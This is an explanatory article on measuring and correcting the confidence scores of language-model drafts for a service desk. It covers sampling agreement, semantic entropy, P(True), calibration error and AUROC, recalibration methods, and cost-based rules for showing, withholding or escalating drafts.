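Because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers. Another way to measure confidence is to sample the model several times and count how many answers have the same meaning.

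Suppose the assistant has found the right returns policy and the software asks the headphones question ten times. Seven answers say "yes, within 30 days", in various wordings, and three say "only if they are faulty". The agreement is the share of samples in the largest group:

agreement = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7

Semantic entropy uses the same groups but takes all of them into account:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

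Here c stands for a group of answers with the same meaning, and p(c) is that group's share of the samples. Some versions weight each answer by its token probability, but counting is enough when the provider doesn't return those. For the headphones:

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

The same result is 0.61 with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 1 if they split five to five, and 3.3 if all ten differed in meaning. Entropy can distinguish cases with the same agreement. If the three minority answers had all differed in meaning, agreement would still be 0.7, but base-2 entropy would rise to 1.36.

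The policy allows the return only if the headphones are faulty, so the seven majority answers are wrong and the three minority answers are right. If seven were right and three wrong, agreement and entropy would be the same. Repeated sampling exposes occasional slips, because they differ from the majority answer, but it can't expose a misreading that the model makes most of the time.

This happens often. On Ni and colleagues' factual questions, agreement averaged 0.63 across ten samples, although only 31% of the answers were correct.

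Three practical details affect the score:

- **The draft on the screen.** Agreement normally describes the majority answer. If the desk shows the first of the ten drafts and that draft happens to say "only if they are faulty", the score should be the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.3.
- **Chance.** If the model says "yes" 70% of the time, a set of ten samples will contain six, seven or eight of them in about 70% of cases. In the other 30%, agreement with "yes" will be 0.5 or lower, or 0.9 or higher, for exactly the same question.
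- **Grouping.** Some software puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, and some asks a language model to compare them. A plain "yes" doesn't follow from "only if they are faulty", so a strict test separates them. A looser one might decide that both answers allow a return within 30 days. Agreement would then be 1.0, and the missing condition would disappear from view.

Sampling takes the most computation of these methods. In Ni and colleagues' tests on one graphics processor, generating a single answer took 0.37 seconds and generating ten took 3.2 seconds. A company can shorten the wait by sending the ten requests at the same time, but it still pays for all ten.

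### The model's probability that its own answer is true

For this method, usually called P(True), the software shows the model the question, the passages and the finished draft, and asks whether the draft is true or false. It then ignores which word the model picks and compares the probabilities of the two:

P(True) = p("True") ÷ (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. This score doesn't depend directly on how many ways the answer can be phrased, unlike the token probabilities of the draft.

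Asking the model whether a suggested answer is true takes one extra request. The reply can be as short as one token, but a model that reasons before it answers needs more tokens. The method also needs token probabilities, ideally for both "True" and "False".

P(True) fails when the model repeats its mistake, because the misreading behind the draft can also lead the model to give "True" a high probability. A separate request with different instructions can produce a different verdict, as it did when GPT-5.5 judged some of its own drafts at T-Tech.

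### Estimators trained on the model's internal states

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, for each token it processes. These contain some information about whether the model's answer is likely to be correct, and a small separate model can learn to extract it.

Ni and colleagues built such an estimator for two sizes of Qwen3. For each answer, it takes two inputs from the model's final layer: the hidden state of the last token and the average of the hidden states across the whole answer. A small four-layer network turns these into a score between 0 and 1. Software marked the model's answers to about 40,000 maths problems as right or wrong, and the researchers trained the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and the mark.

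The trained estimator takes 0.2 milliseconds per answer, a tiny fraction of the time needed to write one. Training it took about 15 seconds because it reused answers and marks from training the language model. A team that starts with a finished model has to generate new answers first, which took 14 hours in one comparison.

A service desk would find it harder to get answers marked right or wrong than to get the computing time. Software can mark a maths answer, but someone who knows the returns policy has to mark an answer about returning headphones. If the markers use last year's policy, the estimator learns to give outdated answers high scores.

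The method also needs access to the model's hidden states, so in practice the company has to run the model itself. The estimator may need retraining when the company changes the model. Ni and colleagues tried their estimator on models trained by two other methods. It generally still helped, but the results became inconsistent for the models whose way of generating answers had changed the most.

### Confidence in one draft or in the model

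A confidence score can estimate either whether a particular draft is correct or how often the model would get the question right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "response calibration" for how well scores match the correctness of single answers, and "capability calibration" for how well they match the model's expected accuracy on a question. Expected accuracy is the share of answers that would be correct if the model answered the same question repeatedly, which the researchers estimated from 100 samples per question.

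These can differ widely, as the ten headphones samples show. Three of the ten answers are right, so the estimated expected accuracy is 0.3.

| | Draft says "yes" | Draft says "only if faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the draft correct? (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 0 | 1 |
| Model's expected accuracy on the question | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of samples that agree with the draft | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Semantic entropy of the ten samples | 0.88 | 0.88 |

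A perfect score for each draft's correctness would give the "yes" draft 0 and the other draft 1, while a perfect score for the model's capability would give both 0.3. Semantic entropy also gives both drafts the same score, because it is calculated over the whole set of samples. Agreement gives them different scores but ranks the wrong draft higher.

Yang and colleagues also calculate the error that comes from using a capability score to judge single answers. If every headphones draft gets a score of 0.3, the average squared error against the ten outcomes is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21, while the error against the expected accuracy is zero. They prove that the gap between the two errors always equals the variance in correctness, here 0.3 × 0.7. The gap is zero only for questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

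An operator about to show one draft needs a confidence estimate for that draft, and Yang and colleagues recommend response calibration for judging a single generated answer. Expected accuracy is more useful before drafting, because if the model usually gets a kind of question wrong, the software can send the question to a stronger model or ask the customer for a missing detail, such as whether the headphones are faulty.

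It is easy to measure the wrong kind of confidence by accident, because small changes turn one kind into the other. "How likely is this answer to be correct?" measures confidence in the draft, while "How likely are you to answer this question correctly?" measures the model's confidence in its own ability. Yang and colleagues deliberately used the second wording, and they changed P(True) in the same way by giving the model the question without an answer. Their trained estimator used the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. If a company copied these prompts to check finished drafts, the scores would not take the drafts into account.

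Ordinary tests might not reveal the mistake. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that always equalled the expected accuracy on the question, whatever the answer was. The score was almost perfectly calibrated, and it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 83% of the time, only because easy questions got higher scores than hard ones. Two different answers to the same question got the same score, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

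Real methods have a milder form of this problem. Xia and colleagues tested ten of them, including token probabilities, stated confidence, P(True) and trained estimators, on 11 language models. The scores stayed steady when only an answer's wording changed, as they should. But most methods often gave similar scores to answers with different meanings.

An operator can check for this without knowing which answers are correct. The headphones drafts "yes" and "only if they are faulty" can't both be right, so if a method gives both a score of 0.9, its scores evidently depend little on what the drafts say. Running a few dozen such pairs through a method before buying or building it would take an afternoon.

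### How retrieval changes what the scores mean

The model's confidence depends on the passages that the search found, whether or not they are the right ones.

Suppose the search returns only the kitchenware chunk that has lost its heading, which reads "Customers may return opened goods within 30 days". A good model will read it correctly, and all ten samples will probably say "yes", giving an agreement of 1.0 and an entropy of 0. P(True) should also be high, because the passage supports the draft. A weaker model that sometimes misread the passage would get a lower score for the same wrong answer.

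A model's expressed uncertainty can flag irrelevant search results, but it is less reliable when the results are incomplete. *I Don't Know* (2026) describes a test in which retrieval systems based on a GPT model and a Mistral model answered 30 questions from different kinds of passages. When the passages were irrelevant, the systems expressed uncertainty in 234 of 240 answers. When the passages were incomplete, the plain GPT system still answered 19 of the 30 questions confidently, compared with 22 when it had relevant passages.

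An incomplete passage is a realistic risk for the headphones shop. If the search returned the general 30-day rule without the paragraph on audio goods, the assistant could easily give a confident "yes". It would probably reply that it doesn't know if the search returned an irrelevant page, such as one about garden furniture.

The researchers also tested versions of the system with an added step in which the model assesses its uncertainty. One version reduced confident answers based on incomplete passages from 19 to 6, but it also reduced those based on relevant passages from 22 to 12, so staff would have lost many drafts that drew on suitable passages.

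Irrelevant passages can lower confidence even when the right passage is also there. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark, added ten random documents to the ten that the search had found. Both accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most retrieval methods on two of three tasks. On the third, the model already did well without documents, and the extra ones made no difference. A model is unlikely to know a shop's own returns policy already, so its confidence scores may shift whenever somebody changes how many passages the search retrieves.

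Search software gives each chunk a similarity score, which measures how close the chunk's embedding is to the question's. The score indicates whether the chunk is about the same subject as the question, so showing it to staff as confidence in the answer could mislead them. This year's audio policy and last year's use nearly the same words, so they would get nearly the same score for the headphones question, but only one leads to the right answer.

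The similarity score isn't a probability either. A score of 0.83 means the two lists of numbers are fairly alike, not that 83% of such answers are correct. A very low score can still be a useful warning that the knowledge base may have no page on the subject.

### What commercial interfaces expose

Many companies use a language model through a provider's interface, and the provider decides which signals they can get. OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its strongest GPT-6 model, GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September and also doesn't accept a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026).

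OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. Reasoning is the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. It can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that wants token probabilities from this family therefore has to use one of the first three models without reasoning. This would give it a better view of the model's certainty but could make the drafts worse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and a company should check the rules for its exact model before relying on token probabilities.

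Even a model that supports token probabilities may not return them reliably. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reports testing four GPT-5 models. All four returned the probability of the chosen token. When asked for two or more alternatives at each step, GPT-5.1 returned them, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced errors. This would affect P(True), which compares the probabilities of two words. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification got an empty list whenever the answer had to follow a fixed data format. These are individual users' reports about older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since.

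For a desk that uses GPT-6 Astra, the choice comes down to this:

| Signal | What it needs | Possible with GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the draft | Probabilities from the provider | No |
| Stated confidence | Ordinary text output | Yes |
| Agreement and semantic entropy | Several answers to the same prompt | Yes, by counting answers |
| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | No |
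| Trained estimator | The model's hidden states | No |

Agreement between repeated answers can still serve as a confidence signal when an operator can't change the temperature, as long as the default setting produces some variety. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also rejects any temperature but the default. An operator can still ask such a model the same question ten times, but can't adjust how much the answers vary.

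The price of ten samples depends mostly on the model. Suppose each request contains 2,000 tokens of instructions and passages and produces a 100-token draft. At the standard prices in OpenAI's changelog, ten drafts cost about a quarter of a cent with GPT-6 Luna. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they cost about five cents, plus the cost of the reasoning. A million questions a month would therefore cost roughly $2,500 with Luna or at least $50,000 with Sol, before any discount for repeated input.

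A company can also draft with one model and get probabilities from another. OpenAI's Decisions interface, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and left its test phase in October, offers the kind of decision model that Laskar and colleagues tested. But a score obtained this way comes from a separate checker and doesn't measure GPT-6 Astra's confidence when it wrote the draft.

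## How well confidence scores match accuracy

To check how reliable its confidence scores are, a company needs past drafts with their scores and someone who knows the rules to mark each draft right or wrong. Researchers do the same with public question sets and mostly report two measures, and a score can do well on one but badly on the other. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from actual accuracy, and AUROC measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

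### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Software sorts the answers into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are right, and gives larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the headphones shop marks 100 drafts:

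| Confidence | Drafts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

The scores differ from accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so scores 13 points too low would give the same result. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. For the shop, this is 85% − 72%, so the scores are 13 points too high on average.

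Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). If the assistant's scores were 80% and 60% and its true accuracy matched them exactly, a sample of 100 drafts would still show an ECE of about 0.05 on average, by chance. A fall from 0.06 to 0.04 after a software update would mean very little in a sample of that size.

A bin's average can also hide large differences between topics. For example, 40 of the 60 drafts at 95% might be about delivery, with 38 of them right, while the other 20 are about opened goods, with only ten right. If the shop lowers the score from 95% to 80%, the score matches the bin's accuracy but is still 30 points too high for opened goods. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) explains more generally that calibrating a single score checks only the average at each value. If the shop has enough marked drafts, it can calculate accuracy separately for each topic.

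### AUROC

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but it has a simpler meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of right answer > score of wrong answer) + ½ × P(scores equal)

A value of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

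The shop has 72 right drafts and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong draft. In 768 pairs, the right draft has a score of 95% and the wrong one 70%. In another 960 pairs, the scores are equal, and each of these ties counts as half. AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) ÷ 2,016, or 0.62, so the scores separate right drafts from wrong ones only a little better than chance would.

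If the shop gives every draft a score of 72%, the drafts' average accuracy, ECE falls to zero because 72% of the drafts with that score are right. AUROC falls to 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to show one draft and hold back another. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that ECE alone can mislead for this reason.

Confidence scores can match a model's overall accuracy without showing which answers are right. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested four language models on sorting IT service desk requests into eight categories and rating their confidence. Given some worked examples, GPT-4o-mini assigned 100% confidence to all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. A statistical correction then changed every score to 48%, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between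 confidence and accuracy, from 0.54 to about 0.02. AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.5, the same as chance, because every ticket still had the same score.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The shop's original scores get 0.210, slightly worse than the 0.202 for giving every draft 72%, because their overconfidence outweighed the useful information they contained. Corrected scores of 80% and 60% get 0.192.

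A company that chose a method by its ECE alone could easily pick the wrong one. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly using questions about a given passage. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 but ranked answers barely better than chance. A trained estimator using the model's hidden states had a worse ECE, 0.22, but ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of about 0.88. The estimator is the better choice because a simple correction can fix scores that are too high or too low but can't fix poor ranking.

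In the same test, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch used only the words of the short answer. It fell to 0.64 when they included the longer explanation and the formatting around it.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, especially on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

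The average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were deliberately false. On science questions and reading passages from a college entrance exam, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

A service desk's assistant might understate its confidence when it drafts an answer from a retrieved passage, because that task resembles the reading test. The same model might overstate its confidence when asked whether a finished draft is right, because that resembles the test with ready-made answers.

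To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had models guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables gave the actual chance. The models were less confident when the range was narrower, but the difference was too small. For guesses within one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the actual chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

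Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. But difficulty is unusually easy to spot in this test, because each question includes how close the guess has to be. A customer's question, such as "Can I return these headphones?", gives no sign that audio goods have a special rule.

Newer models can still be badly overconfident about unfamiliar facts. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on factual questions tied to particular languages and cultures. Most models got only 20–50% right even when they stated more than 90% confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model overall, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, and GPT-5.2-high had 0.34. GPT-5.2-high's calibration, which *MSQA* calls reasonable, is reasonable only compared with that of the other models.

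Confidence scores match accuracy better on more familiar material. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), models answered questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and more than 90% of the answers with low stated uncertainty were right. Exam questions are probably well covered in training data, while a shop's exception for opened headphones almost certainly isn't. All these studies predate GPT-6, so a company using GPT-6 can't assume that the model's confidence is off by a similar amount.

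### Noisy passages and reworded instructions

Giving the model documents doesn't necessarily make its stated confidence reliable. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with three retrieved Wikipedia passages. Depending on the model and search method, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. These are small, older models, so the effect of different passages is more informative than the overall scores.

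The researchers started with one passage that supported the right answer, then added two unhelpful ones. They report the effects for two models based on Llama:

- **Contradictory passages**, which supported a wrong answer, did the most damage to calibration. ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, while their stated confidence stayed about the same.
- **Related passages**, which were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, raised stated confidence and made the ranking of answers worse.
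- **Irrelevant passages** also raised confidence. AUROC fell by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other.

The result for irrelevant passages is surprising because the URAG benchmark found that random extra documents usually lowered certainty. The two studies used different models and measures of certainty, so a company should test its own assistant with extra passages before assuming either effect.

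A search at the headphones shop could easily bring up contradictory passages, such as this year's audio policy and last year's. Liu and colleagues trained models to rely on what they had already learned when passages conflict. Together with other training on noisy passages, this improved expected calibration error (ECE) by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and 8.0% on others. The approach wouldn't help with questions about returns, because the model never learned the shop's policy.

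Small changes to the instructions can also change a score. Xia and colleagues reworded the instructions in ten ways without changing the question, and compared scores only where the answer kept its meaning. On two question sets, scores typically varied by 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the method. For P(True), the variation was 5 to 7 points, so rewording the prompt could lower a draft's score from 80% to 74%.

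Most methods give similar scores to answers with different meanings. This is a bigger problem for a service desk, and no correction to the scores can solve it. Stated confidence scores differed by only 3 to 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

### Correcting scores with Platt scaling

If scores are consistently too high or too low, a company can correct them without changing the language model. This is called recalibration. Platt scaling does it with a smooth curve:

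1. Collect past drafts with their scores, and have someone mark each draft right or wrong.
2. Convert each score p to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A score of 0.95 becomes 2.94, and 0.70 becomes 0.85.
3. Find the two numbers, a and b, that make the corrected scores fit the marks best:

   corrected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × log odds + b))

4. Use the same a and b to correct the scores of new drafts.

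For the shop's 100 drafts, a is 0.47 and b is 0.01. The formula turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.60, matching the accuracy in each bin. It also turns 0.90 into 0.74, although none of the marked drafts had that score. A value of a below 1 makes extreme scores more moderate, while b moves all scores up or down. If a is positive, the drafts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

A related method, temperature scaling, adjusts only how extreme the scores are. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), it removed most of the calibration error for two models. But for Jais, one of the models, 98% of the corrected scores on Arabic questions fell into two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.35, close to the accuracy of guessing. These scores matched Jais's accuracy more closely, but were so similar that they barely helped separate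 good answers from bad ones.

Platt scaling is awkward for stated confidence because models often give exactly 100%, and the log odds of 100% are infinite. Software can treat 100% as 99.9%, but that choice affects the curve. Gupta used isotonic regression instead, partly because stated confidence doesn't fit Platt scaling's formula well.

### Correcting scores with isotonic regression

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, except that a higher original score can't get a lower corrected one. Suppose another 100 marked drafts have four different scores:

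| Original score | Drafts | Correct | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The software works upwards from the lowest score, combining neighbouring groups of drafts until accuracy never falls as the score rises. Drafts scored 0.80 were right less often than those scored 0.70, so the software combines the two groups. Of these 40 drafts, 26 were right, so they all get a new score of 0.65.

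This flexibility is risky with few examples. If only three drafts had a score of 0.99 and all three happened to be right, isotonic regression would raise that score to 1.00. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) says its isotonic method has no protection against such small groups. The paper's alternative, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin and requires at least ten examples per bin.

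With enough data, the choice of method may not matter much. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with either of the other two methods changed ECE by only 0.01–0.03. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which used maths questions, found that isotonic regression often reduced the error most and that 50 marked examples were enough for a substantial improvement. Fifty is a good start for a service desk but leaves only a handful of examples per topic.

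On Gupta's IT tickets, recalibrating the confidence scores with isotonic regression reduced ECE from between 0.33 and 0.59 to between 0.01 and 0.05 across the eight combinations of model and prompt. AUROC changed by at most 0.007. The recalibrated scores matched the models' accuracy much more closely, but were no better at identifying the tickets the models had got wrong.

### The PopQA result

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was about questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Adjusting its confidence scores with isotonic regression, fitted on separate questions, cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029, one of the largest reported improvements.

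The score estimated whether the model could answer a question without looking anything up, which it did for only 22.6% of questions. Giving every question a score of 22.6% would also produce an ECE of about zero, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the corrected score could distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. On the same question set, Xia and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.66 for the stated confidence of 11 other models. If Qwen3-8B's AUROC was similar, a question it could answer would score higher than one it couldn't only about two-thirds of the time.

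Ding and colleagues used the corrected scores to help the model decide when to search for information. Average accuracy, after a deduction for each search, rose from 0.283 to 0.293. The corrected scores evidently helped, but far less than the fall in ECE might suggest.

The score rates the question, not the draft, so it could only help the headphones shop decide whether to search its knowledge base. An assistant should probably do that search for every policy question anyway.

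### Confidence expressed in words

An operator can also correct how confident an answer sounds. If drafts that sound 95% certain are right only 80% of the time, the software could change "You can definitely return them" to something like "You should be able to return them".

Yeh and colleagues tested their rewriting method with five open models on three question sets. They fitted a Platt scaling correction on 30% of each question set and tested it on the rest.

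Rewriting answers reduced calibration error by 38–43% when the correction was based on the original wording, and by 45–59% when it was based on agreement among 20 sampled answers, though sampling takes much more computation. Both versions left much of the error. Just telling the model to express uncertainty worked considerably less well, so the extra steps seem worthwhile for anyone who wants hedged answers.

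Average calibration can miss the harm that one confident mistake does. Yeh and colleagues therefore also estimated how much a reader would have to change their mind on learning the truth. Their measure penalises wrong answers most heavily when they sound certain and readers agree that they do. Such answers scored 2.93 on average, compared with 0.49 for wrong answers that sounded less certain and that readers disagreed about how to interpret.

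The readers in these tests were three small language models, which the researchers checked against human ratings. But at a shop where every standard reply includes "you should be able to", staff may not take the phrase as a warning.

### When a correction stops working

A correction to confidence scores is based on how one model performed on one set of questions under the rules at that time, so it may no longer fit if the model, the questions or the rules change.

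The most obvious reason to recheck a correction is a change of model. In the test about ages at death, Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of 79.8% and scored 53.0%, while o3 stated 54.1% and scored 54.2%. A correction fitted to Haiku would greatly lower its confidence scores, and applying it to o3 would make well-calibrated scores too low. Rewording the instructions caused changes in Xia and colleagues' tests, which suggests that an operator should also check the correction after editing the prompt.

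When policy changes, accuracy can fall while confidence scores stay the same. Of the shop's 60 drafts with 95% confidence, 48 were right, including ten of the 20 about opened goods. If a new policy made all 20 of those drafts wrong while the knowledge base still had the old policy, only 38 of the 60 (63%) would be right, but the correction would still give them 80% confidence. Fitting the correction again to the same data wouldn't help, because those drafts were marked under the old policy.

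A change in the mix of questions can have a similar effect, even if the assistant performs just as well on each topic. After Christmas, the shop might get more questions about opened goods and fewer about delivery. If 40 of the 60 drafts were about opened goods instead of 20, 39 drafts would be right, or 65%. The correction would still give 80%.

Corrections can still work on new kinds of questions. Yeh and colleagues fitted theirs on one question set and applied it to the others, and calibration improved for every combination, though by varying amounts. A correction based on an answer's wording reduced calibration error on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, by 12% when fitted on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 40% when fitted on TruthfulQA itself.

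The researchers found that a correction fitted to one set of questions works well on another when the scores on both sets are wrong in the same direction. This condition is a serious limitation, because Michael and colleagues found that scores were too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A correction fitted to a month of complicated complaints would also lower the scores for simple delivery answers, which were already too low.

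*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* proposes a way to update a correction when the mix of questions changes but nobody has marked the new answers. A signal that takes more computing, such as a larger checker or agreement among samples, scores a batch of recent questions once. The software then fits the everyday score to those results. The paper's experiments use 500 unmarked questions for this step. The method could help the shop after Christmas, but not after a policy change if the larger checker uses the same outdated page.

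### Evidence from service desks

No published study seems to measure calibration for answers suggested to customer-service staff. Gupta's tickets are the closest match, but they are employees' requests to an IT department, and the models only had to choose a category. The best language model got 47.7% right, partly because its instructions didn't explain what vague categories such as "Miscellaneous" meant. A small model trained on 33,486 labelled tickets got 87.9% right on the same test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043 before any correction. For a fixed task with plenty of past examples, training a small model may work better than correcting a large model's stated confidence.

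Dialpad tested decision models' probabilities on contact-centre data, but the task was matching requests to intents, which is much simpler than writing an answer with several claims. *Pinocchio* (2026) suggests using its confidence method in a customer chatbot, but evaluates that use on the same 1,953 test examples as its other proposed uses, not on chatbot traffic. It reports many answers that had a stated confidence of 100% but an estimate below 1% from its method, and all of them were wrong.

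Public tests show what kinds of problems to expect more reliably than how large those problems will be. In Xia and colleagues' tests, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.08 on science questions and 0.39 on PopQA. Yet they ranked answers better on PopQA, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.68. Platt scaling reduced the ECE on PopQA to 0.28 but slightly increased it on the science questions, to 0.10. A company that looked at only one of these question sets would get a misleading idea of both the calibration error and the effect of Platt scaling.

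Calibration seems to be worse on questions that require local knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found significantly poorer calibration on language-specific questions than on general ones. A shop's own policies are even more local, so calibration may be poor on them too. Retrieving the relevant policy should help, but the results with noisy passages suggest that retrieval alone won't solve the problem.

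The shop therefore has to check a sample of its own drafts, and a few dozen is too few. If 48 of 60 drafts scored at 95% confidence are right, the true accuracy of drafts with that score is plausibly between about 68% and 88%. If 192 of 240 are right, the range narrows to about 75% to 85%. Checking 240 drafts at two minutes each would take one person a working day.

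## Deciding which answers to show, withhold or send to a supervisor

Even when the score matches accuracy, an operator must decide what to do with a draft that has, say, an 80% chance of being right. The software can show it to the staff member, withhold it so they search for the answer themselves, or send it to a supervisor first. The best choice depends on how much a right answer saves, how much a wrong one costs and how much a review costs.

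### A rule based on costs

Let p be the chance that the draft is right, G the gain from showing a right answer, L the loss from showing a wrong one and c the cost of a review. Withholding the draft has a value of zero, because the staff member then works as they would without the assistant. Assume for now that the supervisor approves every right draft and rejects every wrong one.

| Choice | Average value |
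|---|---|
| Show | pG − (1 − p)L |
| Withhold | 0 |
| Review | pG − c |

Showing beats withholding when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which is the same as:

p > L ÷ (L + G)

Supervisor review costs c but avoids the loss from wrong drafts, so it is better than showing a draft unreviewed when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is larger than c. Review is better than withholding the draft when the expected gain, pG, is larger than c.

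Suppose a correct draft about the headphones saves five minutes of searching, a wrong one leads to 45 minutes of complaints and corrections, and a review takes two and a half minutes. With five minutes as the unit, G = 1, L = 9 and c = 0.5. Without supervisors, the shop should show drafts with p above 0.9. If supervisors can review drafts, it should show those with p above 0.944, send those from 0.5 to 0.944 for review and withhold the rest.

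The rule works only if p is close to the true accuracy. The shop's drafts with a score of 95% were right only 80% of the time. If the shop used the uncorrected score, it would show these drafts, expecting to gain 0.5 per draft, but would lose 1.0. Reviewing them would gain 0.3 per draft.

L should be an average over all the wrong drafts that staff see, including those they spot in time. It also differs between topics. If the harm from a wrong answer about a delivery date only equals the saving from a right one, L is 1, and the shop should show any draft that is more likely right than wrong. Review would never be the better choice. In debt advice, a mistake could contribute to somebody losing their home. If L is 99, the operator should show a draft without review only when p is above 0.995, so nearly every usable draft needs a supervisor. *AI in advice and advocacy* (Barrett and Beaumont,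 2026) describes the main question for Citizens Advice as how to use AI responsibly when poor advice can have significant consequences.

G can be close to zero. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where a central team answers policy questions from regional staff. dxw, a consultancy, concluded that an assistant won't save time on simple questions that staff can answer from memory. Showing drafts for those questions brings little benefit and some risk.

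### Supervisors who miss errors

Real supervisors miss some wrong drafts. If r is the share they catch, the average value of a review becomes:

pG − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c

Review now beats showing when (1 − p)rL is larger than c, and it beats withholding when:

p > (c + (1 − r)L) ÷ (G + (1 − r)L)

For the shop's costs, the limits change as follows, with review the best choice between them:

| Wrong drafts the supervisor catches | Withhold below | Show without review above |
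|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.944 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.938 |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.931 |
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.907 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.900 |

The lower limit moves much further than the upper one. The shop should withhold the worst drafts instead of sending them to a supervisor, because a supervisor who misses one error in five will let too many errors through from a bad batch. For example, the shop would lose 0.62 on each review of a draft with a 60% chance of being right.

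If supervisors catch less than about 56% of wrong drafts, review is never the best choice at these costs. Rejecting right drafts also narrows the range where review is worth using. A supervisor who catches 80% of wrong drafts but rejects 10% of right ones is worth using only between about 0.85 and 0.92.

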